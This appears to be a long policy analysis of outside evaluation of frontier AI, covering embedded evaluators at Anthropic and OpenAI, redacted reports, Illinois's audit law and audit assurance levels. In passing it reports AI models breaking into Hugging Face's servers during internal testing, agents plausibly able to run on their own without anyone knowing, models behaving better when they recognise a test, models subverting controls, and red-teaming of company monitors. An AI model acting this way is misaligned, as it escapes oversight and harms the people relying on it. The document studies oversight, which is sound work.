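| AISI's automated tests | 1 to 2 weeks | Yes, with time to repeat them |
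| SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days to the final report | Yes |
| Anthropic's written trials with biologists | 3 or 4 days, plus grading | Probably, with people already recruited |
| RAND's cyber trial with 157 novices | September 2025 to January 2026 | No |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | 8 weeks, plus analysis | No |

The window is fairly long for automated tests. The government could run the benchmark in the first week, try better software on any model that came close to the threshold, and spend the second week having experts attack the safeguards. If the experts found a weakness, the developer would still have about two weeks to fix it and let them try again.

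A human study would have to be almost ready before the model arrived. Classified tasks would make this harder because participants would need security clearances, which can take months to get. Few people with clearances also resemble the amateurs that such studies try to represent. Researchers could avoid both problems by using harmless tasks, as Active Site did, but they would still need weeks to run a realistic trial.

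The period when only trusted partners have the model could provide more time. For GPT-5.6, it lasted 12 days. A full 30-day review plus those 12 days would give 42 days, two weeks less than Active Site's sessions alone took.

Leaving out human studies is probably not a great loss when testing for hacking. AISI has already seen models complete simulated attacks by themselves, and an automated benchmark measures that danger directly. The benchmark is less informative about how much a model helps a skilled hacker, but a week of expert probing can provide some evidence of that.

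Biology is different because someone still has to do the laboratory work. If the government extended the order to biological weapons, it would have to supplement the 30-day reviews with regular trials like those Righetti proposes. It could run them at Los Alamos, where the ten-person pilot took place. Los Alamos is a federally funded research centre that belongs to the Energy Department, not the Defense Department.

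## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The American government's 30-day review covers a model that is nearly ready for release. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for months, and something may already have gone wrong. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face's servers during internal testing. A few private evaluators have therefore started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

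### How evaluators moved inside

In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR went beyond the usual queries shortly before release by reading internal documents, sending the company written questions and interviewing key employees.

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. That spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR use their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without any human knowing.

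In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October, METR published the results of a longer exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring.

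When evaluators work on-site, they can ask the engineer who built a system about a strange record, and the company can keep sensitive material on its own equipment. Keeping it there matters because evaluators can be attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But evaluators in a company's offices will also come across more of its trade secrets, sometimes by accident.

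### What the companies promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September 2026 calling on the industry to slow down. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He wrote that Anthropic would do this whatever its competitors did (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12 (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

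The companies promised less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the Accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet the pledge, as described, by hiring a firm to test a finished model through an ordinary interface.

The difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its first agreements with embedded evaluators as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise, and thinks the company is retreating from it. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily.

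### What each evaluator agreed to

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees were working with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, each with a different job.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group will look for attempts by models to subvert the company's controls, and examine whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. METR will search one very large training run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will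 help monitor and debug training.

The table gives the main terms, with a dash where a term is unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Samples and monitoring records from one training run | Models' internal activity |
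| Staff contact | About 15 interviews for its November report | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | – | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – | – |
| Staff approval | – | – | OpenAI must approve each person | – | – |
| Redaction | Predefined kinds of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what qualifies | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information | Confidential information |
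| Escalation | – | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee, or the committee directly | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei and Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These rights are a small concession from OpenAI, but they should stop it from presenting a narrow assessment as a broad one.

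The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Suppose Transluce finds that an unreleased model lies to its supervisors in 5% of tests, and a released model does so in 1%. Transluce could publish only the 1% figure. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would see them. But the public would not, and OpenAI could keep using the unreleased model internally for months.

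### The redacted report on Anthropic

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic shows how much a company can remove when it has the right to redact. The report is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not about weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, compared with three for the March pilot.

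METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

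Readers can still see METR's estimate from benchmark scores, which is that they have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. To understand why METR settled on roughly two, readers have to trust its reading of evidence that outsiders can't examine. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might well have read it differently. That makes the redactions a bigger loss to readers than they would have been if the evidence had been clear.

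Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a competitor could learn a lot from detailed evidence about what speeds up Anthropic's research. But the same reason would justify removing almost any good evidence of rapid progress, and Anthropic itself decided what to redact. It would be better to let another evaluator or a government institute read the complete report and publish whether it agrees with METR.

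The redactions left METR's disagreement with Anthropic visible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August report with the private version. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, while privately it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

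METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's more reassuring wording. The figure is only 1.5% below two, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Without METR's access, the public would have had only Anthropic's wording. This is fairly good evidence that embedded evaluators can correct a company's account of itself, even when they can't publish most of their reasons.

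The November report may also make the current terms look worse than they are, because METR may have been working under older ones. It started the assessment in August, two months before Anthropic announced the current terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that these terms limit redactions to predefined categories, whereas Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report. If METR was working under older terms, its next reports should contain more evidence. If they don't, the predefined categories are probably too broad.

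### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. They call on every frontier company to embed outside evaluators and set out five conditions for doing so. The signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and a policy specialist from METR, who both signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators were therefore partly describing the terms on which they would like to work, though the letter's other supporters include the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

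One condition is independence. The evaluator must control its own report, and the company must not own the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. The letter would also allow a fixed fee, which seems too lenient after what happened with credit-rating agencies.

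Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do very useful work, and it plans to publish some of what it learns, but it would be safer to count it as a technical partner than as an independent check on OpenAI.

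The signatories also want several evaluators with different expertise, covering a range of priority risks. OpenAI has four evaluators, but all are studying how its models behave or whether its safeguards work. Anthropic has a wider mix. It is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. But its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

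On transparency, the letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI has a broader right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", and Anthropic had a similar right over METR's November report. Apollo's terms are better in one respect, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce does well on the related requirement of direct contact with the company's board, as it can take concerns straight to the board committee.

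Protection from retaliation is harder to find in the agreements. The signatories want evaluators to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. METR probably has such funding, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But an AI company can still decline to invite an evaluator back. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second.

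Finally, the letter calls for the same level of access that highly privileged employees have. METR's arrangement at Anthropic appears to come close to this, but none of the OpenAI arrangements clearly does. METR's work at OpenAI covers a single training run, although METR can set its own priorities within it.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard for outside evaluations, as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early users. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This should make its report easier to compare with others, though, as with STREAM, documenting poor access does not improve it.

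Bak-Coleman, who has written two critical essays about the Forum, thinks AEF-1 is also too weak on conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also thinks the standard is too lenient about family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes funding from their father's charity, and then receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation.

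The example is extreme, but some of the gaps matter for real arrangements. If Bak-Coleman is right about the employment check, OpenAI could offer jobs to Apollo's staff halfway through their four months and the standard's checks would not detect it. OpenAI's own protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, which may handle this better. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. Disclosure rules can't fix that weakness, which affects all five arrangements.

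### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Gyges makes the harshest case against relying on METR, arguing that it is not really independent of Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. He cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

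*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the argument to the whole Forum. Many of its members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. People also move between the evaluators and the companies. Rajiv Dattani, for example, has been METR's chief operating officer and a founding adviser at Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

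These ties are a weakness, but they don't show that METR's findings are biased. METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to do either. But one public disagreement can't rule out subtler effects, such as giving friends the benefit of the doubt when evidence is ambiguous, and much of the evidence here was ambiguous.

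It would also be hard to find people with the right skills and no ties at all. Philanthropy has its own conflicts, but an evaluator that refused both company fees and donations would have to rely on government money. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. It is odd for a company to propose how its own evaluators should be supported, though Anthropic may know better than anyone what they need to see.

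Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff with the resident examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its examiners home when it dislikes their findings, because they work for a regulator with legal powers. METR's staff work inside Anthropic by invitation. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. The bank comparison therefore gives Anthropic more credit than it has earned, but METR's reports can still be useful evidence for regulators, investors and the public.

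### Talking to OpenAI's staff

Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on how little contact its evaluators have with employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

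Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If the records were missing and OpenAI declined, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

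Remarks made in conversation are worth checking, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. Involving the company before the conversation takes place is much harder to defend, because an employee with serious concerns might not want a manager to know. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that recent firings at OpenAI expose the risks of letting companies regulate themselves. Whatever the reasons for those firings, they probably won't make employees more willing to speak to evaluators through official channels.

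OpenAI told NPR in reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

OpenAI may well be right to start with narrow pilots, but it promised employee-like access in September, and employees can normally talk to colleagues without asking permission. It could fix the worst problem without giving anyone access to Slack, by letting evaluators hold confidential interviews with a random sample of relevant staff. That would make it hard for OpenAI to tell who had raised a concern.

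OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which was one of seven principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI had described its safety practices inaccurately, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

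### Why they mostly study alignment

Nearly all of this work concerns the company's internal use of AI and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the restrictions on them. They consider these risks urgent because developers already use their best models for important work, and they think the early pilots showed that outsiders can assess the risks.

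These are also the risks for which inside access helps most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and the danger can depend on whether anyone is monitoring the model. An outsider who can only query the model can learn very little about the company's monitoring.

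Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is specifically about models that covertly work against their developers. METR has spent years studying AI agents that act on their own. If these organisations are the first to work inside the companies, their specialities will largely determine what gets examined.

Help with biological weapons is a different danger from subversion, because a perfectly obedient model could provide it. The model could accurately answer a dangerous question from someone who means harm without showing any sign of deception or rebellion. Apollo's search for subversion would miss this, and so would a review of whether Anthropic's monitoring covers its internal agents.

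Evaluators have been testing for such help from outside the companies for years. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments that covered planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Human trials don't need employee-like access either, but they do need participants, a laboratory and time, which none of the embedded arrangements provides. The $71 million committed to METR would pay for about 37 trials the size of Active Site's, so money isn't the only obstacle.

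Even so, embedded evaluators could make human trials better. They could tell trial organisers months ahead when a model was likely to be ready, so that recruitment could begin. They could also check whether participants used a version comparable to the one customers received, which outsiders had to take on trust in Anthropic's 2026 trials. And they could examine a company's own trial records. An evaluator inside Anthropic could probably find out quickly whether its 2025 trial assigned people at random and what its 13-point margin meant.

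This would take much less staff time than running another trial. METR's eleven-week assessment took about an eighth of the staff time of Active Site's laboratory study, and checking the records of a 20-person trial should take far less. SecureBio would be an obvious candidate because it has expertise in biology and already works with both companies. Anthropic would have to give it access closer to METR's, at least to the biological test results, and let it publish its judgment on whether the company's conclusions followed from them.

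The publication rules would need more thought. Evaluators should not publish instructions that help someone make a weapon, so some redactions would be easier to justify than those in METR's November report. But under a rule like Transluce's, which forbids publishing anything about internal-only models, the officials responsible for preventing an attack might not learn about the first model that gives amateurs serious help, even though a board committee would. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body as these arrangements mature. For biological and cyber dangers, the companies should agree to that before the evaluators start work.

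## Illinois's annual audit requirement

METR works inside Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it. But from January 1, 2028, Illinois will require Anthropic and other large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on July 6, 2026, and no other American state has one like it. The auditor checks whether a company follows the law and its own published policy, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to test its models.

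Headlines have blurred this distinction, as in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains more accurately that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards.

### Who is covered

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's default threshold. Only a "large frontier developer" needs an auditor, meaning a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with no product could therefore train the most capable model in the world without hiring an auditor.

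Covered companies will find it hard to avoid the law by leaving. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

The law covers "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This includes models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evade human control, or carry out cyber attacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A model that coaches a human hacker through an attack seems to fall outside this definition, because the hacker is supervising. The law may therefore not cover the hospital example, where an amateur breaks into a network with a model's help.

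The definition also excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere. A human uplift study would be useful evidence on this point, but the law doesn't require one.

### Passing without an outside test

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its internal use of AI. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no notes.

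One of the ten topics is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The company must describe its approach, but the law doesn't say what the approach should be, so the company could promise very little. For example, Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's existing policy as providing for outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

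Suppose a developer copies the phrase "as appropriate" into its framework. It tests a new model with its own staff, decides that outside testing isn't appropriate this time, and releases the model. Months later, the auditor finds that the developer followed its framework in making this decision and reports that it complied, even though nobody outside the developer has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

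A second duty narrows the gap a little by requiring a large developer that releases a new model to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". In this example, the company would have to disclose that it involved none, and customers, journalists and regulators could see that. If it exaggerated their involvement, it would risk a penalty for making a materially misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk. Disclosure might therefore embarrass a developer into hiring evaluators, especially if its competitors did, but it wouldn't help much if none of them did.

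An auditor could check a more specific promise. If a framework promised SecureBio 20 working days with every major new model, the auditor could compare the dates, and the state could fine the company for breaking the promise. But this makes vague promises safer for companies than specific ones. Illinois could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring each framework to name the risks that outsiders will test and give a reason for any they won't test. The EU's Code of Practice goes further, requiring outside evaluation unless an exemption applies.

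Even a strict audit would be a poor substitute for testing before release. Audits happen once a year, while developers release new models every few weeks or months, and the law doesn't require developers to wait for an audit before releasing a model.

### Independence, publication and penalties

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list everyone involved and their conflicts of interest.

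Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. These limits on redaction are tighter than those for METR's November report, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Under the Illinois rule, Anthropic could probably still have justified many of its redactions as protecting trade secrets.

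The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted version. The developer can still apply the redactions if they ask for access to the report. But the law exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. It would be better to give officials the complete report automatically, since they are supposed to enforce the law.

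Only the attorney general can bring a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a critical audit report might supply the evidence, but the report doesn't itself lead to a fine. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to 200 times as much. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

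Apart from its audit requirement, the Illinois law is very similar in scope and substance to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the California and New York laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, and that Illinois adds independent verification. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with annual audits, SB 1047, in 2024. New York initially passed a requirement similar to Illinois's, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither state's law now requires annual independent audits.

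### A fuller kind of audit

Six months before Pritzker signed the law, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed a much more demanding audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect to do some of the auditing. Auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

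Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole because a correct finding about one model can still be misleading. An auditor might find that a chatbot reliably refuses dangerous requests, while the company's own staff use a version with fewer safeguards and more tools. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it might protect its model weights poorly even though its public service is secure, so that a thief could run the model with no filters. Auditors would also look at how the company uses its computing hardware and who makes its safety decisions.

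The proposal has four levels of assurance, which indicate how far readers can trust a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a model, read some documents, interview key staff | Gaps between the documents and what staff really do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
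| 2: moderate | Several months or more | See some of the model's internals, repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff across the company | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Examine any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Also verify the hardware and make unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

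They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, but level 3 not until at least 2027 and level 4 not until late 2027, even with heavy investment.

The Illinois audit doesn't match any level on this scale. It covers internal controls across the company, like a level 2 audit, but it can omit model testing, which even a level 1 audit includes. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a company ran the virology test it promised in its framework, but a level 2 auditor might rerun the test and find that the company had reported only its most reassuring results.

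None of the four levels specifically includes a human uplift study. An auditor who repeats a sample of a company's tests will probably choose automated ones, because repeating a trial like Active Site's would cost more than the rest of a level 2 audit. An embedded evaluator could check the trial's records for far less money, but that couldn't show what a new group of people would do with a newer model.

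Existing practice falls well short of this proposal. Brundage and colleagues surveyed it and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Even those with better access rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model before its release. Evaluators signed confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Some found that the developer had updated the model during the test, which made their earlier results useless, or had switched them to a weaker version without warning when its servers were busy. Most evaluators tested a model once and didn't retest it when the company changed it. The survey found no case of outsiders testing a Chinese model before release.

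Some of this has improved since January, most obviously through the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, but those are still voluntary and each covers only part of what a company does.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result. But a developer can still replace its auditor every year without giving a reason, so an auditor may worry that an unfavorable report will lose it the next contract. Firms bidding for that contract will also know if the previous auditor was replaced after such a report.

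Financial auditing shows how serious an auditor's conflict of interest can become. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking systems it had helped to design, and it had a strong financial reason to keep Enron as a client. The Illinois law bans a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but doesn't define the term or mention consulting. A court might decide that a large consulting contract counts, but the legislature should have made this explicit in the law.

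Brundage and colleagues would restrict such side work and require a cooling-off period for people moving between auditors and AI companies. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and audit firms could not depend too much on one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm specialising in frontier AI would find that hard, because it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there may not be many more than seven companies that need the audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that firms may need other kinds of work. Either way, the rule would favour large accounting firms over organisations like METR.

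A better solution is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. The proposal lists insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as possible sources of money, but doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence about how well they work. Insurers look attractive because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk, but their losses stop at the policy limit, so they have much less reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

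A levy seems more promising, and Illinois already requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The legislature could add the auditors' fees to that bill and have the state assign each company an auditor from an approved list. At $1 million per audit, ten companies would pay $10 million a year in total, and even the smallest would pay less than 0.2% of its revenue. The weakness is that an emergency management agency would have to judge which auditors were competent, so it would need expert advice. It would also have to keep the companies from influencing the list.

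### Will there be enough auditors by 2028?

The X Radio reports that lawmakers delayed the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028. They also clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state agency raised concerns. The extra year should help, because few people do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time on the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

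That is probably enough for compliance audits. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Audits of that size for ten developers would take 280 person-weeks, or roughly a year's work for six people. Accounting and law firms could do much of it, with technical specialists as subcontractors. The Illinois standard of competence seems to allow this, since a firm can meet the requirement for technical experience by contracting with people who have it.

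Brundage and colleagues think existing organisations could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels of audit if they brought in more people, but couldn't meet demand for the deepest audits. Many of the best-qualified people also have conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting academic researchers, including graduate students, and letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks but not lead audits. They would also protect good-faith auditors from some lawsuits, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. The Illinois law doesn't include this protection.

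I worry more about the quality of auditors than their number. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. They want a body to accredit auditors, inspect their work and remove bad ones, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Illinois has not created such a body. Without one, a developer could hire a firm that completes every required step but avoids difficult questions, and the state might not notice until something went wrong.

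## Which body is suited to which test

Illinois will rely on private auditors without creating a public body to inspect their work. Governments have made different choices in other industries. American officials are closely involved in checking aircraft, but they let private laboratories test radio devices and check only the laboratories. Two research schemes use such experience to work out who should test AI models.

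### Lessons from nine industries

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. They scored each from 1 to 3 on up to seven conditions, including how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They also recorded whether the government writes the rules, collects the evidence and judges it.

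| What the government does | Industries, with average score |
|---|---|
| All three steps | Cybersecurity of nuclear plants (2.7), aviation (2.4), medical software (2.3), large online platforms (2.0) |
| Two of the three | Cybersecurity of defence contractors (1.9) |
| Mainly writes the rules | Cybersecurity of power grids (1.9), credit ratings (1.5), accounting (1.4), radio devices (1.4) |

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps for choosing an auditor. The first is to assess criticality. Independence matters most when the possible harm is severe and uncertain, claims are hard to check, and the information is sensitive. In that case, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised. The second step is to assess efficiency by asking who has the staff,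 skills and access, or could build them. Private firms are better suited when many audits are needed, as long as the auditors don't need sensitive information. The third step is to choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, they want public bodies to take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, require deep access to a model and involve sensitive information. They would leave simple benchmarks, reviews of company governance and most security audits to private firms under public oversight.

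This advice depends on how dangerous AI is, which the scheme can't determine. Stein and colleagues gave AI a score range of 1.7 to 2.9. At the low end, AI resembles industries where the government mainly writes rules, and at the high end it scores above nuclear plants. The scheme also describes what governments do, not whether it works, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. They scored credit ratings low for potential harm to outsiders, yet misleading ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

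One estimate is that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of staff for AI audits. One method used for the estimate was to scale other regulators' staff to the size of the AI industry, assumed to be $25 billion in American revenue. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear figure is very weak because it multiplies a real staff of about 40 by more than 30.

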